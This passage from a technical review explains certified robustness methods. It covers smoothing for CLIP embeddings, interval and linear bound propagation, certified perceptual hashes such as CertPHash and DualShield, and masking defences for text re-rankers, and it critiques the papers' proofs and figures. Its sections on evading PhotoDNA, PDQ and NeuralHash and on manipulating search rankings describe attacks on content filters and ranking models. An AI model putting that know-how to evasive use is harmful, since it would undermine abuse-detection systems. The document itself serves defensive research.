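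Here are two cases, both with S = 0.97 and σ = 0.5. In the first, the similarities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the captions have little in common (ρ = 0.1). This gives γ = 0.894, which allows a turn of about 27 degrees, and the certified radius is 0.13. In the second, the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25 and the captions are alike (ρ = 0.8). This gives γ = 0.997, which allows a turn of less than 5 degrees. The allowance for noise alone is larger than that, because S = 0.97 guarantees a cosine similarity of only 0.94 even without an attack. The radius is therefore negative, and nothing is certified. Certifying even a tiny attack would require S above 0.998.

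CLIP behaves more like the second case. In Waseda and colleagues' test, clean images had an average similarity of only 0.31 to their own captions.

Xia and colleagues tested classification and caption retrieval with CLIP and their two added networks. For classification, they used 50 ImageNet classes and trained a one-layer final network, or head, that compares its output with a learned prototype for each class. For retrieval, they used COCO, a set of everyday photos with several captions each, and did no task-specific training. The table gives the share of images for which the answer was both correct and certified at each L2 radius.

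| Task | σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.5 | 95.9% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| COCO, top caption | 0.125 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| COCO, top caption | 0.25 | 56.1% | 45.2% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| COCO, top caption | 0.5 | 56.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

At a radius of 0.25, the certified share is 79.0% for classification and 10.8% for retrieval with σ = 0.25. With the same noise in both tasks, the retrieval figure is only 4.4%. Retrieval's lower clean accuracy explains some of the gap, but its certified share also falls much further below its clean accuracy. The main reason is that retrieval has smaller margins. Classification's fifty learned prototypes can spread out, whereas thousands of captions describe similar scenes, and many photos have a wrong caption that fits almost as well as the right one. Counting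 a retrieval as correct when a right caption is anywhere in the top five raises the certified share only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

For classification, certifying through the embedding certifies almost as much as ordinary smoothing on the same network. Both methods certify 79.0% at radius 0.25, and ordinary smoothing certifies 73.3% at radius 0.50. Removing the added networks makes a much larger difference, lowering the embedding method's result at radius 0.25 to 45.3%.

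At radius 0.50, Xia and colleagues could certify the class of 72.6% of images, but could guarantee a cosine similarity above 0.5 for only 37.2% of CLIP's embeddings. They attribute the gap to embeddings that can drift a long way without crossing a decision boundary. A likelier explanation is that the classification certificate concerns the output of the trained head, which is steadier under noise than CLIP's own embedding. Large drift within a class is possible in general, but not for most images when there are 50 classes. If an embedding could keep its class at similarities below 0.5, it could turn more than 60 degrees in any direction without changing class. Two such embeddings from different classes would have to be more than 120 degrees apart, and no three directions can all be that far from one another. At most two of the 50 classes could therefore contain such embeddings, so for nearly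 every image, keeping the class requires a cosine similarity above 0.5.

The same argument casts doubt on some of the retrieval results, which use no trained head. With σ = 0.25, the paper certifies the top caption for 9.3% of COCO photos at radius 0.50. At the same noise and radius, it could guarantee a cosine similarity above 0.5 for none of its ImageNet photos. The two sets contain different photos, but it is hard to see why the embeddings of COCO photos would be so much more stable. The 10.8% certified at radius 0.25 presumably includes the same doubtful cases, so it may also be too high.

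The lack of a correction for sampling error in S also affects these results, especially at large radii. For example, if an image with γ = 0.7 just reaches a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5, the sharper correction described earlier reduces its radius to about 0.86 with 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001.

### Searching a gallery of photos

In image search, the competitors are stored photos, and several of them may be right answers. Wu and colleagues count a search as successful if the nearest stored photo is of the same class as the query. They define the margin d as the distance to the nearest wrong photo minus the distance to the nearest right one. An attack that moves the query's embedding changes each distance by at most the size of the move, so d shrinks by at most twice that amount. The search therefore succeeds if the embedding moves less than d/2.

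This rule is simple but conservative, because the triangle inequality ensures that d/2 is never more than m, the exact distance to the boundary between the two photos. In the dog and cat example, it gives 0.13 instead of 0.14. The gap is much larger when the two photos are close together and far from the query. For dog and wolf, d/2 is 0.09, while the exact distance is 0.68.

Combining the rule with their bound on the smoothed embedding's movement, Wu and colleagues get the certified radius

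$$R = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac d8\right)$$

for embeddings of length 1. Suppose the nearest right photo is 0.5 away and the nearest wrong one is 0.9 away. Then d is 0.4, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.13. After subtracting 0.07 from the margin for sampling error, it is 0.10. Since smoothed embeddings are never more than 2 apart, d can't exceed 2, and no query can have a radius above 1.35σ by this formula.

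Wu and colleagues ran their main experiment on 120,053 photos of products for sale online. They trained an encoder with 128-dimensional embeddings on 11,318 products and tested it on 1,000 others. Adding more noise let them certify larger radii but lowered the success rate at small ones. Training the encoder on noisy photos helped at every noise level they tried. Embeddings with more dimensions were also more robust, which they attribute to wider margins between products.

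The certificate guarantees a photo of the same product, but not the same photo. That suits a shopping site, but it may not be enough for someone who needs to find one particular document. The margin also involves smoothed embeddings of the stored photos, so the owner has to smooth the whole gallery. At about three minutes per photo, a gallery of 10,000 takes 500 hours on one graphics card. This only has to happen once, but every new photo can reduce the margins of existing queries, so the owner has to recompute those. (An attacker who can add photos deliberately is a separate problem.)

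### Certifying a written answer

A certificate for a vision-language model's written answer would need a margin for each word choice and a bound on how much a change in the embedding can change the language model's output. Nobody has a useful bound of that kind for a large model. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates for decisions may not cover open-ended answers.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* smooths the whole system instead of the embedding. It adds noise to the image, keeps the prompt fixed and generates an answer for each noisy copy. A second model, called the oracle, then reduces each answer to a label, because votes for exact wordings would scatter over too many possible texts to be useful. The label can be harmful or harmless, one of a robot's fixed commands, or a group of answers with the same meaning. Ordinary smoothing then certifies the majority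 label.

The oracle makes mistakes, and the paper corrects for them in the two-label case. If q is a lower bound on the share of answers that the oracle labels harmless, and ε is the oracle's error rate, then the share that really is harmless is at least

$$p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944, so the correction increases the certified radius from 1.28σ to 1.59σ. Using a high estimate of ε to be cautious is risky, because a higher ε gives a larger radius. The paper also proves that q itself is a valid bound for any ε below one half, and using q is safer.

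Both results assume that the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction, but a real safety classifier may not be. A classifier that passes 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one will label 56% of answers harmless when only 45% are, so the majority label will be wrong. An evaluator would need to measure the two error rates separately, on answers to noisy images.

The procedure groups answers by meaning, comparing each new answer with those already stored, so an answer's group can depend on which answers came first. For example, "a tower" might match both "the Eiffel Tower" and "a radio mast", though those two don't match each other. But the smoothing proof requires a fixed rule that gives each noisy image the same label regardless of the order.

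A certificate for the label "harmless" guarantees only that more than half of the answers to noisy copies of the image are harmless. Suppose 99% are harmless for the clean image. An attack of size σ could reduce that to 91%, and an attack at the edge of the certified radius could reduce it to barely more than half. If the deployed model answers from a single noisy copy, its answer could be harmful almost half the time, and the certificate would still be correct. To prevent this, the developer would have to take the vote for every request and show only answers that the oracle has passed, which means generating many full answers for each one shown.

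## What can bound propagation prove, and what happened when it was applied to image hashing?

Bound propagation computes a range that provably contains every output an attacker could cause. It starts with the whole set of inputs the attacker could submit and calculates how each layer of the network can change that set. Randomized smoothing certifies an average over thousands of noisy copies, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Bound propagation uses no noise and avoids that chance of error. For most networks, though, the range is too wide to be useful unless developers train the network to keep it narrow.

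### Pushing a box through two layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second layer outputs y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). The clean input (0.5, 0.4) gives y = 0.8, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

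1. The inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Adding and subtracting the limits puts a between 0.7 and 1.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. ReLU leaves a alone and raises b's lower limit to 0.
4. The smallest a minus the largest b gives y ≥ 0.4, and the largest a minus the smallest b gives y ≤ 1.1.

For a linear layer with weights W and offset v, a box with center c and half-widths r becomes a box with center Wc + v and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. IBP therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

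The true range of y is 0.6 to 1.0. IBP gives a wider range because it treats a and b as independent. For y to reach 0.4, a would have to be 0.7, which requires x₁ = 0.4, and b would have to be 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.6. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

If the last layer produces an embedding, the result is a box around the clean embedding. Suppose the photo at (0.8, 0.6) gets a box that lets each entry move by 0.08. In the worst corner, the embedding is (0.72, 0.68), which is still nearer to "dog" than to "cat". Boxes give looser bounds when embeddings have many entries, though. Even if each of 768 entries can move by only 0.01, the corners of the box are 0.28 from its center.

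### Replacing boxes with straight lines

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each number depends on the inputs. ReLU(b) isn't a straight line, but for b between −0.1 and 0.3 it never rises above 0.75(b + 0.1) and never falls below b. Using the upper line in the formula for y gives

$$y \;\ge\; a - 0.75(b+0.1) \;=\; 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.075 \;\ge\; 0.55.$$

Using the lower line gives y ≤ a − b = 2x₂ ≤ 1.0. The x₁ terms in a and b cancel, which IBP could not take into account.

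| Method | Proven range of y | Proves that y stays above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.4 to 1.1 | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.55 to 1.0 | Yes |
| Exact calculation | 0.6 to 1.0 | Yes |

An exact calculation treats b ≥ 0 and b < 0 as separate cases, because the network is linear in each. Every ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for all networks. The best verifiers use linear relaxation to rule out most cases early, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that they often still cannot solve hard instances.

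### Training a network to have tight bounds

Certified training computes the loss from the proven bounds instead of from an attack. Suppose y is the right class's score minus the wrong one's, with the usual loss log(1 + e⁻ʸ), and the clean loss is 0.37. A perfect attack lowers y to 0.6 and gives a loss of 0.44, which adversarial training would try to reduce. IBP's lower bound on y is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51, and certified training reduces that loss instead. No attack within the perturbation limits can raise the loss above 0.51, so certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss under attack.

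Training with IBP usually works better than training with linear relaxation, even though IBP's bounds are looser. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter relaxations produce a loss with jumps, which is harder to minimise. The other is that training with IBP changes the network so that its boxes become tight. In the tiny network, for example, if training removes x₁ from b, then b is always negative, y equals x₁ + x₂, and the box is exact. But the network now computes a simpler function, and the same pressure across a large network reduces accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues note that certified networks generally do far worse on clean data than ordinary ones.

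Newer methods relax that pressure by mixing in attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point, then propagates a much smaller box around it. Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with one that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the predictions an adversarially trained teacher makes on the clean ones. None of these mixed losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training does not prove robustness, and the certificate comes from a verifier that checks the trained network.

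*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that, roughly speaking, networks with certified interval bounds can approximate any function. It also cites later work that found fundamental limits on what intervals can certify. According to *Position* (2025), interval bound propagation (IBP) and linear relaxation could handle only a narrow range of architectures until recently, and only recent work goes beyond ReLU.

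### Limiting how much each layer can stretch

Developers can also build a small Lipschitz constant into the network. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, and ReLU doesn't stretch them at all, so multiplying the layers' largest singular values gives an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. In an ordinary network, this bound is too loose to be of much use. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the example of a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235, while the product is about 10 billion.

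The remedy is to limit every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. Spectral normalisation divides the weights by their largest singular value. Orthogonal layers allow only weights that preserve lengths, as a rotation does. Convex potential layers subtract a scaled correction from their input, in a form that provably never increases distances. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the embedding never moves further than the image does. The photo with a margin of 0.14 gets a certified radius of 0.14, with no sampling.

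Two things offset this gain. Nearby images must now have nearby embeddings, so margins tend to shrink. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 also undoes part of the guarantee, because it magnifies changes in short embeddings.

The layers also restrict the network's design. Delattre and Cao say Lipschitz networks need more data or parameters than ordinary ones and are hard to scale. Standard self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because its internal scores grow with the square of the input. Modified versions have one, but the bounds grow with the number of tokens and become useless when there are thousands. The CLIP encoders in the earlier experiments are transformers, so this method can't certify them without modification.

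### Hashes that recognise known images

A perceptual hash is a short embedding for finding copies of known images. A platform stores the hashes of illegal or copyrighted pictures, hashes each upload and reports a match if the distance to a stored hash is below a threshold. A perceptual hash should change little when an image is resized or compressed, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely when one pixel changes.

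*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) describes three widely used perceptual hashing systems. More than 70 companies use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009 and produces hashes of 144 numbers. Meta's PDQ produces 256-bit hashes. Apple designed NeuralHash, which produces 96-bit hashes, to find images of child sexual abuse on its devices.

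An attacker can attempt evasion, altering a known image until it stops matching its stored hash, or collision, altering an unrelated image until it matches a stored hash. Collisions could get an innocent person's picture flagged or flood moderators with false alarms. As in face verification, raising the threshold makes evasion harder but collision easier.

Evasion is very easy with full access to the network, but researchers disagree about how easy it is in practice. Madden and colleagues studied attackers who can only submit images and see the resulting hashes. They allowed about 5,000 queries per image and capped visible distortion. PDQ resisted at least 99% of these attacks. They conclude that all three systems are notably robust, but their strongest attack evaded PhotoDNA for 92% of images. Other groups had broken PDQ far more often with up to eight million queries.

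### How CertPHash trains and checks a hash

Bound propagation suits hashing fairly well, since hash networks are small and the matching rule is a simple distance. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, built the first hash with certificates of this kind. They train a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ, using the existing system's hashes as labels, with a loss in three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda L_{\text{collision}} + \mu L_{\text{functionality}}.$$

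The evasion term is a proven upper bound on how far an attack can push the network's hash from the label. The collision term uses a proven lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different images under attack. If the PDQ threshold is 90 bits and the bound is 70, this term is 20. The printed formula averages the distance over pairs, so the term can reach zero while some pairs still match. The functionality term penalises layers whose bounds grow too wide and layers where active or inactive ReLUs dominate. It fades out as training raises the attack size from zero to its target.

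After training, the verifier checks for evasion by bounding the hashes that all allowed changes to an image can produce and testing whether they all stay within the threshold distance of the clean hash.

The collision check starts with all hashes close enough to match image A and works backward to a region that contains every image that could produce them. It does the same for image B. If the regions don't overlap, no image can match both. To rule out a collision, the defender also needs the evasion certificate, which ensures that an attacked copy of B still matches B. The lack of overlap then ensures that the copy doesn't match A.

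### Two headline figures from two networks

The result given in the abstract is 100% certified no-evasion and 95% no-collision for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, compared with 0.01% and 0% for adversarial training. These figures come from different networks, and the 100% figure is for one trained on COCO photos, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with PhotoDNA labels. The table gives the share of COCO images with an evasion certificate at each attack size.

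| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, at 1/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash, at 8/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The adversarially trained network scored 0.01% because the verifier's bounds were too wide to prove anything, not because attacks nearly always succeed against it. When Yang and colleagues ran evasion attacks with L2 changes of about 3.7, 69% succeeded against that network and 1% against CertPHash. The certified network is much harder to attack in practice, though the gap is smaller than the certificates alone suggest.

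The no-collision figure, 95.41%, comes from a four-layer network trained with PDQ labels on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The reverse calculation was too demanding for the larger network. Even on MNIST, Yang and colleagues had to limit it to images whose pixel values all lie within 96/255 of the original's.

Because of that limit, the search regions of two originals can't overlap if the originals differ by more than 192/255 at any one pixel, whatever the hash does. Digits are light strokes on a black background, so most pairs probably differ that much somewhere. An attacked "3" changed to match the hash of a "7" would then usually lie outside the region searched for the "7", and the check would miss it. If the check works as described, an undefended network should also pass easily, but it scored 0%. The description may leave out part of the calculation, so it is hard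 to know what the 95% score means.

Training CertPHash on COCO took 5.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 6.5 hours for adversarial training and 1.2 for ordinary training. Once trained, it hashes each image only once, with no noisy copies. Yang and colleagues also trained a version on explicit images and certified all 6,000 of its explicit test images against evasion at 8/255. They did not certify this version against collisions, but tested it with attacks. None of the safe images matched an explicit one at 8/255, but 21% did at 32/255.

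The main network is still small, with about 3 million parameters. Yang and colleagues timed the training of networks with up to 100 million parameters, but they don't report certified rates for them. They argue that hashes have to run on phones anyway, which is reasonable for hashing but doesn't help developers of larger encoders.

### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense*, from August 2026, protects existing hashes without retraining them. Its method, DualShield, has two parts. When a platform compares an upload with a reference image, it adds Gaussian noise to both, hashes them and checks for a match. It repeats this many times and takes the majority result. This is ordinary randomized smoothing with "match" and "no match" as the two classes, and the certificate covers changes to the upload.

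The other part happens before an image is published. An optimiser changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 so that altered copies match the image more reliably under noise, while unrelated images still don't match. The owner publishes this hardened version, and the platform stores it as the reference.

The tests covered eight hashes. Two were versions of CertPHash called C-PDNA and C-PDQ, which imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ respectively. The evasion figures below are averages over white-box attacks with L2 norms of up to 40, 90 and 180 on 512 × 512 images.

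| Hash | Evasion, undefended | Evasion, DualShield | Mean certified L2 radius | Unrelated pairs matched, DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100.0% | 20.6% | 0.2987 | 0.0% |
| DINOHash | 100.0% | 14.0% | 0.2993 | 0.0% |
| HybridHash | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.2993 | 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100.0% | 3.3% | 0.2993 | 0.0% |
| SimDINO | 100.0% | 43.7% | 0.2993 | 0.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100.0% | 12.0% | 0.2993 | 0.0% |
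| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.2993 | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.2993 | 100.0% |

Average attack success fell from 98.6% to 43.8% with smoothing alone, and to 11.8% with hardening as well. Hardening therefore provides a large part of the protection, but it works only if the defender controls an image before anyone else has it. It suits an artist or a company that generates images, but can't help with illegal pictures already in circulation.

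The 11.8% may also be too low. The hardening step averages its gradients over the random noise, but the description of the white-box attack doesn't include this averaging. An attacker who used it might succeed more often.

*DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025) uses adversarial training but provides no certificate. It trains a hash on attacked images, using features from Meta's image encoder DINOv2, to trace the origin of AI-generated pictures. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger system, which also includes encryption and an AI-image detector. White-box attacks evaded the undefended hash every time, even at the smallest norm tested, but these norms allow large changes to an image. A norm of 40 spread evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image changes each pixel value by about 11 grey levels.

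Hardening also visibly changes the texture of some images, and it made one hash, SSCD, much worse at recognising ordinary edits. After hardening, cropping images to 90% of their width and height let 79% of them escape SSCD, compared with 2% before. Rotating them by two degrees let 69% escape, so an attacker could evade the hardened hash with most images without a white-box attack.

### Why seven hashes have the same radius

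DualShield used noise of σ = 0.10, 5,000 noisy pairs for each certificate and α = 0.001. By the earlier formula for the sampling ceiling, the largest radius these settings can certify is

$$0.10 \times \Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/5000}\big) = 0.10 \times 2.993 = 0.2993.$$

Seven of the eight hashes average exactly that radius, so their noisy pairs must have matched essentially every time, for all 300 image pairs tested per hash. The radius therefore depends on the number of samples, and with 100,000 instead of 5,000, the same seven hashes might have reached 0.38. It can't show which hash is more robust. SimDINO and C-PDNA have the same radius, yet the strongest attack evaded SimDINO 98% of the time and never evaded C-PDNA.

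The smallest attack norm in the tests is also over 130 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover those attacks. DualShield's resistance to them is an empirical result.

### A hash that matches everything

In the last row of the table, C-PDQ has no successful evasions and the maximum radius. But it also matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated ImageNet photos, with or without DualShield, so as a filter it would flag every upload.

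A lenient threshold can't explain this. *Double Down on Defense* counts two hashes as matching if at most 20% of their bits differ, which for PDQ is 51 of 256. Yang and colleagues allow 90, so any two hashes that match under the 20% rule also match under theirs.

The better explanation is that the hash has partly collapsed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, hashed 1,000 COCO photos and measured each bit's entropy, which is 1 if the bit is on for half of the images and 0 if it never changes. Real PDQ averaged 1.00. CertPHash's PDQ version averaged 0.50 when trained at 2/255 and 0.43 when trained at 8/255. From the 0.43 one can work out that two random photos differ in only 41 to 55 bits on average, compared with 128 for real PDQ. That is well inside the 90-bit threshold and close to the 51-bit one. (Some of the same people wrote *RD-PHash* and *Double Down on Defense*, and both works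 promote alternatives to CertPHash, so an independent test would be useful.)

PDQ itself may be part of the cause. Each of its bits records whether one component of the image's coarse pattern is above or below a cut-off, and Jiang and colleagues found that most components lie close to that cut-off, so a tiny change flips their bits. Training a network to predict these bits under worst-case changes penalizes every wide bound, and when the network can't predict a bit reliably, the safest output is the same value every time.

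Entropy doesn't fully account for the result, because an average distance of 41 to 55 bits would leave some pairs above 51. The training images may matter too. Yang and colleagues' published experiments with PDQ labels used only handwritten digits. *Double Down on Defense* doesn't specify which CertPHash network it tested, but if that network was trained on digits, it hadn't learned to tell photographs apart.

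None of CertPHash's certificates would have revealed the problem. A fully collapsed hash gives every image the same output, so it passes every evasion certificate at every attack size. Under DualShield, all 5,000 noisy pairs match, and the certified radius is 0.2993.

The collision certificate doesn't detect a constant hash either. Yang and colleagues define a collision as a pair of images that don't match at first but do after an attack, so their check covers only pairs whose clean hashes are more than the threshold apart. With a constant hash, every pair already matches, so the check has no pairs to test and finds no violations. The paper doesn't report how many digit pairs it excluded for already matching.

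During training, the collision term does penalise a constant hash, and without it Yang and colleagues saw many more false matches. Their PhotoDNA-based networks scored 0.98 on average at telling altered copies from other images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But that score depends only on whether copies are closer than unrelated images, not on any particular threshold. Dividing all distances by ten would leave the score unchanged, though every pair might then fall under a fixed threshold of 1,800.

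Even without a full collapse, a hash can match many unrelated images. Before DualShield, C-PDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs under the 20% rule, so a harmless photo checked against a database of a million known images would produce about 59,000 false matches. An evasion certificate for a hash is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of unrelated images that match before any attack, measured at the same threshold and on the kind of images the system will receive.

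## What can be certified when the attacker edits words or adds documents?

When an attacker edits words or adds documents, a proof has to count the edits or documents instead of measuring a radius.

### Why a radius doesn't identify the safe sentences

Suppose a search engine's top result provably stays the same as long as the query's embedding moves by less than 0.3. Adding the word "not" might move the embedding by 0.1 or by 0.6, and the only way to find out is to run the encoder on the new sentence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word query has about 170 billion versions that differ in exactly two words, which is too many to check. A ball around each token embedding, as in the earlier example, may contain no other token.

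Researchers therefore define the perturbation set in discrete terms, usually in one of these ways:

- The attacker may change at most d words, each to any other word. Insertions and deletions usually fall outside this set because they shift every later word.
- The attacker may change every word, but only to a synonym on a fixed list. If each of 20 words has eight synonyms, there are about 10^19 possible sentences.
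- The attacker may add at most k documents, with any content, to the gallery, and leaves the query alone.

A certificate for three changed words doesn't cover a sentence with ten synonyms swapped in, and a synonym certificate doesn't cover a single typo.

### Putting synonyms in a box

Interval bounds can cover all 10^19 synonym combinations at once. Suppose the word embedding of "good" is (1.0, 2.0), "great" is (1.4, 2.2) and "fine" is (0.8, 1.6). The convex hull of these points is a thin triangle. Interval bounds use a box around it with sides parallel to the axes, from 0.8 to 1.4 on the first axis and from 1.6 to 2.2 on the second. With one such box for each word position, the bounds on the network's output hold for every combination of synonyms.

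The box also covers a lot of space outside the triangle. If "poor" were at (1.2, 1.7), it would be in the box but not the triangle, and the certificate would require the same label for "a good film" and "a poor film".

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the word embeddings themselves so that these boxes shrink. For a word w with synonyms s and M randomly chosen unrelated words u, the loss is

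$$L = \Big\|\max_{s}\,|\varphi(w)-\varphi(s)|\Big\|_1 \;+\; \alpha \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u}\min\big(\|\varphi(w)-\varphi(u)\|_1,\;\alpha\big),$$

where φ gives a word's embedding and the first maximum applies to each dimension separately. For "good", the largest gap to a synonym is 0.4 on both dimensions, so the first term is 0.8. The last term pushes unrelated words apart until they are α away, which stops all words from collapsing to a single point.

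The table shows certified accuracy for a small convolutional network on three sets of reviews. Each word has up to eight synonyms, taken from its nearest neighbours in a standard embedding space.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, fixed word embeddings | 76.7% | 88.7% | 69.2% |
| Trained word embeddings, ordinary training | 72.4% | 89.5% | 66.9% |
| Trained word embeddings and interval bounds | 84.8% | 93.7% | 77.0% |

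Tighter boxes provide much of the certified robustness even without certified training, but they have to be tight in every dimension. When Wang and colleagues penalised only the widest dimension, certified accuracy on IMDB dropped from 84.8% to 60.6%.

The accuracy these certificates guarantee is also close to the accuracy measured under attack. When a genetic algorithm searched for harmful synonyms, the best network kept 86.1% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 IMDB reviews, while an undefended network fell to 8%. But the method hasn't spread to current language models, because interval bounds become loose in a transformer's attention layers. The proof also covers only the synonyms on the list, so it guarantees nothing against an attacker who uses others.

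### Hiding the edited words

Random masking works with any model and needs no synonym list. The system makes many copies of a text, hides randomly chosen words in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. If a mask hides every word the attacker changed, the clean and attacked copies are identical, so the model gives the same answer to both.

Take a five-word sentence and masks that leave three words visible. There are 10 ways to choose the three. If the attacker changed one word, 4 of the 10 choices avoid it, so the mask hides the edit 40% of the time. If the attacker changed two words, only one choice avoids both, and the chance is 10%. For n words, of which s stay visible and d have changed, the chance is

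$$P(\text{all edits hidden}) = \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

The attacker can influence only the remaining copies, so no answer's share of the vote can change by more than Δ = 1 − P. In the five-word example, one edit could shift 60% of the votes, which is too much to certify anything.

Certificates can cover more edits when texts are longer or a larger share of the words is masked. If a 50-word text keeps only five visible words, one edit can shift 10% of the votes and five edits can shift 42%. A model that gives the right answer on 95% of masked copies would then have a certificate for five changed words, since 95% minus 42% is still above half. But it has to reach those answers from a tenth of the text, so the masking rate involves the same trade-off as σ in Gaussian smoothing.

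### RobustMask and the top ten search results

Many search engines first retrieve a long list of candidates and then use a slower model to re-rank them. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to certify the re-ranking step. They call a ranking certifiably top-K robust if no document below position K can enter the top K after the attacker changes up to R of its words. The method averages each document's relevance score over masked copies, then compares the score gap between documents K and K + 1 with the most that R edits could add to a document's score.

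They tested it on MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries with passages averaging 58 words, and on TREC DL 2019, a smaller set with more careful relevance labels. They report a certified top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method that assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. They also report certificates for over 20% of top-ten candidates even when the attacker changes up to 30% of the content. Ranking quality on clean text barely fell.

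The proof behind these rates has an error. An edited document's average score can rise by at most βΔ, where β is the average score of the masked copies that still show an edited word. The printed theorem also divides this bound by the number of possible masks, which makes it too small. Suppose each mask leaves one word of a two-word document visible, both original words score 0, and the attacker replaces one with a word that scores 1. The average score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the printed bound is only 0.25. A 58-word passage with 60% of its words masked has about 10^16 possible masks, so dividing by that number would let almost any gap certify almost any edit. The published rates are well below 100%, so the code presumably omits the division.

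The value of β is a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues estimate it by choosing edited positions at random, but an attacker would choose the words that score highest. The safe value is 1. At that value, with six of 58 words visible, changing 17 words could raise a document's score by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and neighbouring search results seldom differ by that much. The 58% and 20% are therefore better read as the paper's estimates than as guarantees.

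The measured results are more convincing. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on TREC DL 2019 by changing at most 5% of a document. These figures are labelled as defence success in the paper's table heading but discussed as attack success in its text. BERT is the re-ranking model, and BGE is a widely used dense retriever, an encoder that embeds queries and documents separately.

| Model and defence | Query pasted into document | Meaningless matching text | Fluent trigger phrase | Word substitution |
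|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| BERT, trained on perturbed embeddings | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| BERT, trained on real attack text | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| BERT, 60% masking | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| BERT, 90% masking | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| BGE, none | 97.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| BGE, 60% masking | 14.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

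The percentages suggest about 42 test cases, so each case changes a result by more than two percentage points. Even so, pasting the query into a document nearly always worked against both undefended models. Training on perturbed embeddings protected less well than training on real text against all four attacks, which is consistent with the evidence from chatbots.

### CluCERT and the meaning of a word budget

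*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to GPT-3.5. A language model first cuts the input down to its most important words. CluCERT then masks some of these at random and fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. It embeds the resulting sentences, keeps only the largest cluster of similar ones, and takes a vote over GPT-3.5's answers to them.

The experiments used 2,000 examples from each dataset, with 1,000 altered copies of each example. The certified radius is the number of words an attacker may change in the shortened text.

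| Dataset | Task | Masking alone | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 1.24 words | 1.58 words |
| AG News | Topic of news articles | 2.78 words | 3.51 words |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.80 words | 1.16 words |

Filling the gaps with synonyms undermines the proof, which assumes that the clean and attacked copies are identical when the mask hides the edit. Suppose an attacker changes "the response was thoughtful" to "the response was rude" and the mask hides the last word. The program may then write "considerate" in the clean copy and "impolite" in the attacked one. The shortening step is another problem, because one edit to the original text can change which words are kept. The appendix also replaces a worst-case quantity with an estimate that assumes independence.

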